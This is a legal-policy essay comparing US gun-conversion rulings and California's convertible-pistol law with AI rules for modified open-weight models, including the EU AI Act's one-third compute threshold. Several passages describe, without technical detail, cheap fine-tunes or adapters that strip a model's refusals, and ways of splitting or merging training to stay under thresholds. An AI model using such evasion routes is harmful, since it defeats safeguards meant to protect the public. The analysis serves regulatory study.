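ATF decided that the FRT-15, made by Rare Breed Triggers, was an illegal machine-gun device and ordered the company to stop selling it. When the company kept selling it, the government sued under a law against continuing fraud, according to FindLaw's *United States v. Rare Breed Triggers LLC* (2024). In September 2023, Judge Nina Morrison in New York barred further sales. She found that the government was likely to win and that the company had put tens of thousands of customers at risk of prosecution, the Associated Press (2023) reported. In July 2024, a month after the Supreme Court decided *Cargill*, Judge O'Connor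 in Texas, who also heard the gun-kit case, reached the opposite conclusion. He said his ruling followed from *Cargill*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rule Expanding 'Machinegun' Definition Struck by Texas Judge* (2024).

Both cases were on appeal when the Department of Justice (2025) announced a settlement in May 2025, so neither appeals court chose between the two readings. The government agreed to allow sales and return seized devices. Rare Breed promised not to design versions for pistols and to enforce its patents against copies that could threaten public safety. The ban on pistol versions is a sensible precaution, but it comes from a contract with one company. The definition of a machine gun does not distinguish a forced-reset trigger in a pistol from one in a rifle.

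Fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued over the change of policy. They dropped the case in April 2026 after receiving information that ATF had kept its promise not to send the devices into states that ban them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New Jersey v. Bondi*. Those state bans still apply. ATF's *Rare Breed Triggers' FRT-15s and Wide-Open Triggers (WOTs) Return* (2026) set a June 1 deadline for owners to request their devices, after which the agency would dispose of the rest. ATF still treats auto sears and the "switches" that convert pistols as machine-gun conversion devices, and the deal does not cover them.

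### The pistol-brace rule and its six factors

The National Firearms Act also covers rifles with barrels shorter than 16 inches. Barrel length is easy to measure, but the statute also applies a purpose test, because it defines a rifle as a weapon designed, made and intended "to be fired from the shoulder". A heavy AR-15-style pistol may have a short barrel without being a rifle, because it is meant to be held in the hand.

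In 2012 a company asked ATF about a "stabilizing brace", an attachment for the back of such a pistol. The company described it as an aid for people with disabilities or limited strength. ATF replied that the brace did not turn a pistol into a rifle. Other companies then submitted braces of different designs, and ATF decided that some of them did turn a pistol into a rifle.

ATF tried to explain the difference in 2021 with a draft worksheet for scoring a weapon's features. It received more than 237,000 comments, many of them complaining that the worksheet was confusing and too complex. The final rule of January 2023 dropped the worksheet. Under that rule, a braced pistol could count as a rifle if the attachment had enough surface area to rest against a shoulder and other factors pointed the same way. There were six of these:

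- whether the weapon's weight or length matched that of similar rifles
- whether the distance from the trigger to the back of the brace matched that of similar rifles
- whether the sights worked properly only from the shoulder
- whether the surface at the back belonged to a part that the gun needed in order to operate
- how the manufacturer marketed the weapon
- how people in the general community were likely to use it

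Owners whose guns now counted as short-barrelled rifles had until May 31, 2023 to register them tax-free. Otherwise they had to fit a longer barrel, permanently remove the brace, hand in the gun or destroy it.

Several courts blocked the rule for particular plaintiffs within months. In November 2023 a Texas court suspended it nationwide, and in June 2024 another judge in the same district struck it down. ATF's *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached "Stabilizing Braces"* (2026), the agency's proposal to withdraw the rule, acknowledges the problems courts found. A Texas judge had found all six factors "impermissibly vague". The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held more specifically that the rule had no standard for how much surface area was enough, and that ATF had not explained how it would evaluate marketing or decide which uses were representative of the community.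 The court did not object to weighing many factors, provided that the agency defines and explains them.

The Supreme Court upheld ATF's eight-factor gun-kit rule in *VanDerStok* without ruling on whether each factor was clear enough.

In its May 2026 proposal, ATF acknowledged that it had never actively enforced the brace rule and that the rule, which was meant to reduce confusion, had added to it. The agency wants to return to the statutory definition alone and classify each weapon individually. Comments were due by August 4, according to PolicyRisk's *Courts Tell ATF* (2026). In a comment letter, *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached Stabilizing Braces* (2026), Senator Schiff's office said the proposal was one of more than 30 ATF rule changes that together threatened decades of progress on public safety. The proposal was not yet final when the office sent the letter in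 August.

Withdrawing the rule would remove a bad explanation without replacing it. ATF's examiners would still have to judge whether a braced pistol was designed to be fired from the shoulder, and they would presumably look at similar features, but owners would no longer have a published list of them. The agency's argument that every design is different has some merit, though it was also classifying weapons one at a time between 2012 and 2023, when the confusion began.

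### Predictability and evasion

The gun cases only partly support the obvious lesson that people can predict how an exact test will apply but can also design around it, while a many-factor test is harder to evade but may leave them unsure in advance what is lawful.

The machine-gun definition was clear when applied to M16s and auto sears. For bump stocks, ATF reversed its position after almost a decade, and the federal appeals courts and then the Supreme Court were divided. Because of the definition's exact wording, the dispute was about the meaning of "function" rather than how dangerous the guns were. Numerical thresholds are usually more predictable than verbal tests, but a threshold is not much use if the category it applies to is vaguely defined. Owners of braced pistols could measure the barrel and still not know whether they had a short-barrelled rifle. An AI law that applied to every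 "new model" above some amount of training compute would have the same weakness unless it also specified when a fine-tuned model counts as new.

How much harm evasion does depends on what the test measures. A bump stock keeps the trigger moving, as the definition requires of a lawful rifle, but lets the rifle fire several times faster than a skilled shooter can with a finger alone. If Congress had set a limit of 300 rounds a minute, companies would no doubt have sold devices that fired 299, but these would have been slower and so less deadly in a crowd. Similarly, an AI developer that stays just below a limit on compute may still release a very dangerous model, because better training methods can get more ability out of the same computation. If the limit is instead on what the model can do, such as how often it breaks into a defended test network, the developer has to make the model less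 dangerous to stay under it. Such limits are harder to administer, because a gun's rate of fire depends on who is shooting and a model's score depends on how hard the testers try.

ATF never really enforced the brace rule, so it is unknown whether the rule would have resisted evasion. A test that considers the whole product is harder to evade than one that considers a single feature, since a company cannot get a weapon past it by changing only the sights. But some of the six factors would have been easy to manipulate, such as advertising, which a company can rewrite quickly.

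Sellers cannot easily manipulate community use, but relying on it makes a product's legal status depend on what strangers do with it. That would be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, who cannot see what most users do with the weights. A model released for translation might be regulated as a hacking tool two years later because a criminal forum had started using it.

The Eighth Circuit's objections suggest a middle course, with the agency publishing ranges for each factor and worked examples of products on either side of the line. This would give people much better notice. It would also give designers more specific thresholds to work around, so the agency would have to keep revising its examples as new products appeared.

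### Is a separate add-on like a conversion part?

People who modify open models often share only the change, such as an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that alters a model's behaviour when loaded with it. If a law covered only complete models, someone who published an adapter might have no duties, because the file does not work without the model. The conversion clause in gun law closed a similar gap by counting an auto sear, a part that makes a rifle fire automatically, as a machine gun even if its owner has no rifle.

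The closest match in AI is an adapter that only removes the refusals from one specific model. Ordinary fine-tuning software is more like a drill press, which can help to make an illegal weapon but has many other uses. An adapter for writing crime fiction that weakens refusals as a side effect falls between the two, and a clause limited to parts designed "solely and exclusively" for conversion would not cover it. Someone could also easily evade that clause by training a refusal-removing adapter to write better poetry as well, then arguing that conversion was not its only purpose. The looser wording for combinations of parts, "designed and intended", would be harder to evade and might suit a bundle of an adapter, instructions and software tools.

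*Cargill* exposed a more serious limitation, which is that a conversion clause covers a part only if the result meets the main definition. Sotomayor argued that the clause "naturally covers devices like bump stocks", but the majority held that a rifle fitted with a bump stock was not a machine gun. An AI conversion clause would have the same gaps as its main definition. If a law defined covered systems by training compute alone, an adapter that took almost no compute to make would not normally turn an uncovered model into a covered one, however dangerous the combination. To cover such an adapter, the law would have to name the dangerous ability it produces, such as detailed help with making a biological weapon. Models also refuse many requests for content that is merely rude or embarrassing, and an adapter that removed only those refusals should not count.

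The rule on possessing a full set of parts would be the hardest to apply to AI models. Collecting every part of a machine gun usually takes some effort, but anyone with an internet connection can download a model and an adapter within hours, and safety researchers routinely need both. It would be fairer to regulate whoever publishes or sells an add-on whose main effect is to give a model one of the named abilities, and to exempt researchers who share it privately for testing.

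## Convertible pistols: regulating the product that others convert

California already prohibited the small devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun, as well as their use. Since July 1, 2026, Assembly Bill 1127 has also barred dealers from selling the pistols that are easiest to convert. These are ordinary semiautomatics that are legal to own, but the law restricts their sale because someone else might convert them afterward. New York, Connecticut and Maryland have since passed similar laws, according to *Landmark Legislation Closing DIY Machine Gun Loophole Goes Into Effect*, from the office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel, one of the bill's two authors.

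### A named part and a conversion test

The Austrian company Glock makes the great majority of these pistols, so people call the conversion device a "Glock switch". It replaces the plate at the back of the slide (the part that moves back and forth with each shot) and interferes with the trigger mechanism so that the gun keeps firing while the shooter holds the trigger.

*AB 1127* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Senate Committee on Public Safety, sets out the bill's definition of a "machinegun-convertible pistol". The pistol must have a cruciform (cross-shaped) trigger bar, and someone must be able to convert it readily, by hand or with common household tools, by replacing the backplate with a switch. The definition excludes pistols whose conversion requires any further engineering, machining or change to the trigger mechanism, pistols with a hammer, and pistols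 whose trigger bar is shielded from a switch. A plastic notch moulded into the rear of the frame does not exempt a pistol, because the bill declares that a notch does not prevent ready conversion.

The trigger bar test is close to a bright-line test, since an examiner can open the gun and look for the bar. The conversion test resembles the federal test for gun kits but leaves less to judgment. ATF weighs eight factors, including equipment and expertise, whereas California specified the tools and the part to be replaced. California did not set a time limit.

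Under California law, a convertible pistol becomes a machine gun only when someone fits a switch, and possessing it is then a felony. AB 1127 puts the unconverted pistol in a category of its own, with lighter rules that apply mainly to businesses. In the gun-kit case, by contrast, a kit that a buyer could readily convert already counted as a firearm, with all the duties that follow. For dealers who break AB 1127's rules, the committee's analysis lists a fine of up to $1,000 for a first offence and up to $5,000 for a second, which can also lead to the loss of the dealer's licence. A third offence is a misdemeanour and ends the licence.

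The exemptions are broad. Owners can keep their pistols, and private individuals can sell them to each other if a dealer handles the transfer. Dealers can sell stock they received before January 1, 2026. Police forces and the military can still buy new pistols. The committee worried that people would stock up and resell at a markup, although California's limit of one gun purchase a month would slow them down. It also found no clear reason why the prison service could buy the pistols but the Department of Motor Vehicles, which employs sworn officers, could not.

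### Why lawmakers turned to the pistol

Supporters of regulating the pistol argued that the bans on switches weren't working. The gun-control group Brady told the committee that a switch costs $25 online or can be 3D-printed, and that fitting one takes a screwdriver and a few minutes. One of the weapons in a 2022 gun battle in Sacramento that killed six people and injured twelve was a converted Glock, and officers recovered more than 110 shell casings. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, put the top rate of fire at 1,200 rounds a minute, which is faster than an M16. Neither committee's analysis counts the converted pistols in the state, so their figures are better evidence of how easy and deadly conversion is than of how common it is.

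Police have to find switches one at a time, and anyone with a 3D printer can make more. A manufacturer can change a design once and protect every pistol it makes afterwards. Shari Cantor, the mayor of West Hartford, supported such a redesign in testimony to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Gabriel added that most handgun designs do not have the flaw. This is probably the supporters' best fact, because it means a manufacturer can remove the flaw and still sell a working pistol.

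The California Senate Committee on Public Safety nonetheless expected the measure to stop dealers from selling any of the 54 Glock models on the state's list of approved handguns. It called this "effectively a blanket ban" on one brand and asked whether it was a sufficiently tailored response to criminal misuse.

### Glock's redesign and the approved list

In October 2025, the month Governor Newsom signed AB 1127, Glock announced that it would discontinue many of its pistols and replace them with a "V Series", a move widely seen as an attempt to block switches. But California's approved list was an obstacle, because it requires newer pistols to have features such as an indicator showing when a round is in the chamber. Older Glocks were exempt because the company had submitted them before that requirement existed. Gun Owners of California, which opposed AB 1127, complained that the list was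 already keeping out newer Glocks designed to be incompatible with switches. If so, the list was blocking the kind of design change that AB 1127 would soon require.

The final text partly addresses this problem. According to CalMatters' *AB 1127* (2025), a maker can change only the design features that made an older listed pistol convertible and have the modified pistol approved without the newer features. The maker must submit it for laboratory testing before January 1, 2027.

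According to Bonta, a redesigned pistol must have features that effectively prevent someone from installing a switch and that cannot be defeated or removed with common household tools. A machinist with a workshop might still be able to convert a pistol that meets this standard, because the law does not require conversion to be impossible.

### The duty of "reasonable controls"

AB 1127 also adds to the 2022 Firearm Industry Responsibility Act, which requires gun companies to maintain "reasonable controls" against theft, trafficking and sales to dangerous buyers. Those controls must now include reasonable steps to prevent people from installing and using switches. The attorney general, city and county lawyers, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

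According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a court presumes that a company lacked reasonable controls if its conduct created a foreseeable risk of the harm and it could have prevented or substantially reduced that risk. The company then has to prove that its controls were reasonable. The committee also wrote that a company would violate the Act if it "failed to prevent" a switch from being installed or used. That reading seems too strict, because the Act requires reasonable procedures rather than a guaranteed result.

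In 2024 a federal court blocked the Act's separate rule on "abnormally dangerous" products but left the reasonable-controls provisions in force, because the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge them. Suits for damages must also fit an exception to gun makers' federal immunity from most claims over crimes committed with their products.

### What the courts have done so far

Gun-rights groups sued over AB 1127 soon after Newsom signed it, then dropped the case. On the day the law took effect, the Justice Department (2026) filed its own suit, arguing that California cannot ban the country's most popular type of handgun. The department relied on a statute about patterns of rights violations by law enforcement officers and asked for an immediate order halting the law.

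In July, Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani denied the Justice Department's motion to halt California's law, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. She wrote that there "may be merit" to the claim that it unlawfully restricts access to the pistols, but that the department's use of the statute was novel and "not obviously sound". She also doubted that the law would cause irreparable harm while people could still buy the pistols from private sellers or from dealers' old stock. In *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*, the gun-rights writer Edwards (2026) quotes the order at length and criticises it for treating the Second Amendment as a second-class right.

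Two other judges addressed that question in the autumn, at a preliminary stage, and disagreed. In Maryland, Judge Richard Bennett declined to suspend the state's law. He found the law consistent with a tradition of restricting "excessively dangerous weapons" in response to their criminal misuse (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *Federal Judge Keeps Maryland's Glock Ban in Place for Now*). He stressed that a 3D-printed device can turn these pistols into combat weapons, a development the country's founders could not have foreseen. The appeals court above him had already upheld Maryland's ban on AR-15s and similar rifles, which made his conclusion easier to reach.

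On September 30, hours before Connecticut's ban was due to start, Judge Kari Dooley blocked it. The state had compared its law to two older kinds of regulation: bans on machine guns and "proving laws", under which officials tested guns for safety before sale. Edwards (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Halts State's Ban on Glock Sales* that she did not think the comparison was completely without merit. But proving laws ensured that guns were safe when sold, and nobody disputed that Glocks were. Six weeks earlier, Judge O'Connor had found similar laws a poor match for the gun-kit rule.

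Dooley also objected to the law's cut-off date, which exempted existing pistols. *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026) quotes a passage in which she wrote that the state had not explained why a pistol made on September 30 needed no regulation when an identical one made 24 hours later did. The exemption makes it harder to argue that the pistols are too dangerous to sell, but it does not prove that Connecticut thought them harmless, because legislators often apply safety rules only to new products to spare existing owners and sellers the cost. Connecticut's attorney general said the state would keep defending the law.

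Judge Dooley considered the pistol as the dealer hands it over, while Judge Bennett considered what it can become with a cheap part.

Connecticut's law also uses the phrase "readily converted". Glock argued that the phrase should not cover its pistols and was unconstitutionally vague if it did, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*. The company later said that state officials had given it no clear answer when it asked about particular models, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*.

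A new suit challenged New York's law in August. In late November, Glock and other manufacturers brought a third case against Maryland's law, which took effect on October 1 but does not ban sales until January 1, 2027. The Baltimore Focal's *Third Lawsuit Challenges Maryland's Ban on 'Machine Gun Convertible' Pistols* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that California's law cost one of them, Shadow Systems, 11 percent of its business. In early December, the US Supreme Court heard arguments on Connecticut's AR-15 ban in a case identified as *Grant v. Higgins* by Greenwich Free Press' *Attorney General Tong Releases Statement Following US Supreme Court Oral Arguments*. The Court's decision could change the outcome of all these cases.

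### Should lawful buyers pay for other people's crimes?

Opponents say the laws punish the wrong people. Lawrence Keane, the chief lawyer of the gun industry's trade association, told The Shooting Wire (2026) that states should hold criminals accountable instead of taking ordinary firearms from law-abiding citizens. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects to regulating a handgun for what "it could become" in the wrong hands. Edwards says that anyone with a saw can turn a legal shotgun into an illegal short-barrelled one, and that nobody would ban all shotguns for that reason.

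The shotgun example is a good test of the principle, but California's definition is narrow enough to pass it. Any shotgun has a barrel that someone could saw, so a maker cannot prevent the problem through design, whereas most pistols are not vulnerable to a switch in the way a Glock is. Gun Owners of California goes too far in saying that nearly any semiautomatic pistol could count as convertible, because the definition requires a cruciform trigger bar.

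Lawful buyers give up very little if they can buy a redesigned pistol at a similar price. But if the approved list keeps the redesigned pistol out, they lose a popular and reliable handgun because of other people's crimes. The law's benefit will come slowly because it lets current owners keep their convertible pistols.

### What a matching rule would ask of original developers

A similar AI rule would bar the original developer from releasing weights that an outsider could readily convert into a system that gives a specified kind of dangerous help, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. As under AB 1127, the unconverted model would not count as the dangerous system, and the modifier would still be responsible for the conversion.

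The drafters would need an equivalent of "common household tools". They should base it on what a competent modifier with a moderate budget could do, even if most people who download the model could not do the work themselves. Each pistol needs its own switch, so a pistol rule can reasonably depend on what an ordinary owner can do, but one skilled team can convert a model for everyone. A test limited to publicly available scripts and data plus a few hundred dollars of rented computing would therefore be too lenient.

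A specific design feature to regulate would be harder to find in an AI model. The closest match to the cruciform trigger bar is probably dangerous knowledge that stays in the weights, guarded only by refusal training. Refusals that a small fine-tune can remove are the counterpart of the plastic notch, and a law could declare that they do not count as protection. But an inspector cannot open a model and see what knowledge it contains, so a checkable rule might have to depend on the developer's records, for example on whether the developer filtered specified material out of the training data. The developer would know in advance how to comply, but the model might still acquire the dangerous ability from other material, or from a textbook that a user supplies later. A rule that names a feature can also go out of date. If someone invented a switch for pistols without a cruciform trigger bar, the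 California ban would not cover those pistols until the legislature amended it.

A general duty to take reasonable steps against tampering would adapt to new attacks, but developers would have much less warning of what a court might require. California's presumption would be severe if applied to developers, because people remove safeguards from open models so routinely that the risk is always foreseeable. Each case would then depend on whether the developer could have prevented or substantially reduced that risk. Developers could argue that no known defence reliably stops a modifier who has enough time and computing power. Plaintiffs would answer that the developer could have kept the weights private. A legislature that adopted such a duty should say whether withholding the weights counts as a reasonable control. Otherwise, judges will decide whether open release is lawful.

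California could demand a redesign because safer pistols already existed. No one has shown that a highly capable open-weight model's safeguards can withstand a determined modifier. Until someone does, a strict rule would in practice require developers to leave the dangerous ability out of the model or not release the model. That may be justified for a few abilities that could cause mass casualties, but it would be hard to defend for everything a model is trained to refuse.

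AB 1127 exempts private sales, but a similar exemption would defeat the purpose of an AI rule because models are so easy to copy. Its shortcut for redesigned pistols is worth adopting. If every modified model counted as a new system, a developer that strengthened an old model's safeguards would face a full set of new duties, while the weaker version stayed online. The law should let the developer release the stronger version after testing only the changes.

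## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

In the European Union, a developer can update its own model without creating a new one, but an outsider who changes that model may become legally responsible for the result. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, allows for this but doesn't specify how large the outsider's change must be. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, said in July 2025 that an outsider will probably take on a developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

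### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the provider is based and even if the model is free. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two signs of such a model: more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. Some models are general-purpose without showing both signs, while others show both but fall outside the category, such as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

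Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, and give product makers the information they need to build on the model. A provider outside the EU needs a representative inside it. The Act waives the documentation and representative requirements for models under a free and open-source licence. An open-weight model may not qualify, because the Commission excludes licences that prohibit commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users.

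A second tier of duties applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, and an open-source licence does not exempt it from these duties. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The 500-billion-parameter example model from the first section took about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, or about ten times the threshold.

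A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute into the tier if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

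One of the Act's recitals, which explain its binding articles, mentions that people may fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act does not say when this makes the modifier a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission took the view that most changes should not. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a difference is that the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

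The Commission expects that much training to change a model significantly. It reasons that the training takes a lot of new data, so the modifier should account for copyright. The training can also change a powerful model's risks in ways the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen, so the modifier should do its own safety testing.

The threshold is a fraction because a fixed amount of compute would treat large and small models differently. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and if a modifier retrains the whole model, the parameters cancel out:

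modification compute ÷ original compute ≈ new tokens ÷ original tokens

For ordinary retraining, then, the threshold is a third of the number of tokens the original developer used. One model in the Commission's annex has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on another 12 trillion to reach the threshold. The threshold for the example model is about 11.3 trillion tokens, although each token takes about 800 times as much computation as it does for the smaller model.

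If a modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes the compute threshold for the original's tier. The threshold for the modification is then about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original is a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) if it is any other general-purpose model.

In the lower tier, a modifier has lighter duties than an original developer. Its documentation need only describe the changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need only cover the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the second-tier duties.

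### The rule applied to the example model

A third of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The table compares three changes to the example model with that threshold and with the lower threshold for modifiers who cannot know the original model's training compute.

| Change | Compute used | Line at 3.4 × 10^25 (original compute known) | Line at 3.3 × 10^24 (original compute unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
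| Fine-tune on 10 million tokens | 3 × 10^19 FLOP | Below | Below |
| Retraining on 2 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Below | Above |
| Retraining on 12 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Above | Above |

The fine-tune uses about a millionth of the compute at the first threshold. At the speed the Commission's annex assumes for the H100, a common AI chip, the fine-tune would take about 17 chip-hours, while reaching the threshold would take about 19 million. The result is the same whether the 10 million tokens are used to teach the model hospital terminology or to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

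In the second row, the outcome depends entirely on what the modifier can find out about the original model's training compute. Anyone can work out the number of parameters from an open-weight model's files, and many developers publish the number of training tokens, so the fallback threshold should matter mainly when a developer keeps the token count secret. The difference between the two thresholds can be even greater in the lower tier. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is 3 × 10^24, about ninety times the fallback threshold, so developers who publish their training compute help modifiers by letting them use the higher figure.

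### The earlier draft and the developer's own updates

*Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes an earlier draft, on which the Commission consulted in April 2025, that used fixed amounts of compute for modifiers. The draft set the general-purpose threshold at 10^22 FLOP, which Freshfields, a law firm, notes was lower than the final figure. A modifier became a provider at a third of the draft threshold, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A company fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model would have reached that amount with about 7 billion tokens, or roughly 1,700 chip-hours on H100s. Under the final rule, if the original developer had trained the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the company would reach the threshold at 5 trillion tokens.

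The final rule is much more lenient than the draft for powerful models. The draft set the line for modifying a model with systemic risk at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, however large the original. Under the final rule, a company that knows the example model's training compute could retrain it with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and stay under the one-third line. A new model trained from scratch with that much compute would be at more than three times the threshold for systemic risk.

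The draft also covered modifications that took a smaller model's total compute past 10^25 FLOP, but the final guidelines have no equivalent rule for modifiers. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model that took 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification is 22 percent of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold. Unless the Commission can show that the change was significant despite its size, neither the developer nor the modifier has to do the safety testing that normally applies at that level under the Act.

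The other major change is that an original developer's own modifications no longer create a distinct model, as they could under the draft. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the final threshold applies only to downstream actors. Everything that the developer or its contractors do to a model from its main training run onward now counts as part of the same model. If the original developer retrains the example model on another 12 trillion tokens, it is updating an existing model, while a rival that does the same work has probably become the provider of a new one.

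The distinction is less unfair than it sounds, because the developer must keep its documentation current and continue to assess systemic risk for as long as the model is on the market. But it does not have to start again with every update, so it can strengthen an old model's safeguards without the kind of obstacle that Glock's redesigned pistols faced in California.

### Certainty for small modifiers

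Most modifiers can apply the rule quickly. The hospital with its small fine-tune is so far below the threshold that it does not need to consider these duties. The European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines presents the high threshold as a way to let the "vast majority of developers" build on existing models without an excessive burden. A Commission spokesperson told reporters that companies should find the 10^23 FLOP criterion fairly easy to check, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

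Certainty matters here because the penalties are large. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a €15 million fine could bankrupt a start-up. Few AI modifiers face the uncertainty that owners of braced pistols did, who had to weigh six vague factors to find out whether they were breaking the law.

The one-third threshold is less exact for the few companies near it, because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30 percent margin of error. If the developer's figure of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP could be off by that much, the true threshold is anywhere between about 2.4 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute for the retraining on 12 trillion tokens falls in the middle of that range.

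It is also hard for anyone else to check. An inspector cannot tell from a model's weights how much training the modifier gave it. The Commission can demand records, but it first has to suspect something. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute.

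### Changes that compute does not measure

The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It is a worse proxy for risk, because removing safeguards takes very little training compute and adding scaffolding takes none, though the Act has separate rules for products built on models. The rule can also cover modifications that don't increase risk. A company that retrained the example model on 12 trillion tokens of legal and medical text in Europe's smaller languages might make it more useful without making it more dangerous, but it would still have to meet all the duties for systemic risk.

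The one-third rule is hard to apply to merged models. The training compute behind every model in a merge counts towards the total for systemic risk, so merging two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train produces a model over the 10^25 threshold, even if the merging itself took almost no computation. It is unclear whether the second model's training also counts as compute "used for the modification". If it does, anyone who merges two models of similar size, including a hobbyist, far exceeds the one-third threshold. If it does not, merging will practically never make anyone a provider, even when the merged model is much more capable than either original.

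For a distilled model, the Commission counts the compute used to train the smaller model and to generate any training data that is not public, but not the compute used to train the larger "parent" model. The small model distilled from the example model in the first section takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, which is enough to count as a general-purpose model in its own right, so the company that releases it has at least the copyright and data-summary duties. A company that stripped the safeguards from the parent and released it would probably have none, although its model would be far more capable.

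### Splitting the work

A modifier planning to use 40 percent of the original compute could try to stay under the one-third threshold by splitting the work into two modifications of 20 percent each. The guidelines have no explicit rule on adding up a modifier's successive runs. Splitting the work probably would not help a single company, because the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and a court could easily treat a planned series of runs as one modification. Hiring contractors to do half the work should not help either, since a company that has a model developed on its behalf counts as the provider.

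The difficult case is a chain of unconnected companies. Suppose three companies in turn download the latest version of a model and retrain it, each using 33 percent of the compute used on it so far. The total grows by a factor of 1.33 each time, so after the third company it is about 2.35 times the original. Together, the three have then used more compute than the original developer, but none has crossed the one-third threshold. This can happen without anyone planning it, because people routinely modify open models that others have already modified.

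The Commission could close the gap by counting all the training since the last version that had a provider. That would be hard on the company that crossed the threshold, which might have done little of the training and might not know what the earlier companies had done. Splitting is also a problem only with people who can use close to 10^25 FLOP, and someone who only wants to remove a model's refusals doesn't need to split the training.

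### Could the Commission reach a cheap but dangerous change?

The wording of the guidelines probably allows removing a model's refusals to count as a significant change even below the one-third threshold. The test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly, and the one-third figure is only an indication of this. The Commission says it will always have to assess individual cases. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, also describes case-by-case assessment, with a general presumption of significant change above one third. Removing refusals may not give a model any new ability, but the Act defines systemic risk partly by reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and safety. A frontier model that will help anyone make a pathogen poses a greater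 risk to public health than one that refuses.

A modifier would have good arguments in reply. In its FAQ, the European Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, so a company that relied on that sentence could fairly object to a fine. The guidelines also state that a model below 10^23 FLOP may exceptionally count as general-purpose, but they contain no similar statement about modifications below one third.

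A further difficulty is that the Commission justified safety duties for modifiers by saying that the original developer could not have foreseen the new risks, but every developer of an open-weight model can foresee that someone will strip its safeguards. By that logic, the original developer should deal with the danger before release, as part of its own risk assessment. This works reasonably well for a model like the example, whose developer has to do such an assessment anyway, but badly when the original is below the systemic-risk tier. Developers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

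The obligations may also not apply to many of the people who strip safeguards. A provider must supply the model in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free, and an anonymous hobbyist might not meet that condition. For those who do, the obligations are poorly suited to what they did. A company that stripped the example model would have to provide cybersecurity protection for weights that anyone can already download. The hospital whose fine-tune accidentally weakened the same safeguards could face the same obligations.

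The Commission would have its strongest case against a company that knowingly sells a frontier model without its safeguards. Even then, the case would be stronger if the Commission first amended the guidelines to name the kinds of change that count regardless of compute. It would also need a way to measure such changes, and its Joint Research Centre has proposed measures of how a model's behaviour shifts. The EU's Court of Justice would still make the final decision, since the guidelines do not bind it.

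### Changes and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left its model duties largely unchanged. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, added new prohibitions and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the 10^25 FLOP presumption or to the lists of duties in either tier. One of the new prohibitions can apply to a system that lacks reasonable safeguards against making sexual images of real people without their consent, regardless of how much compute went into it.

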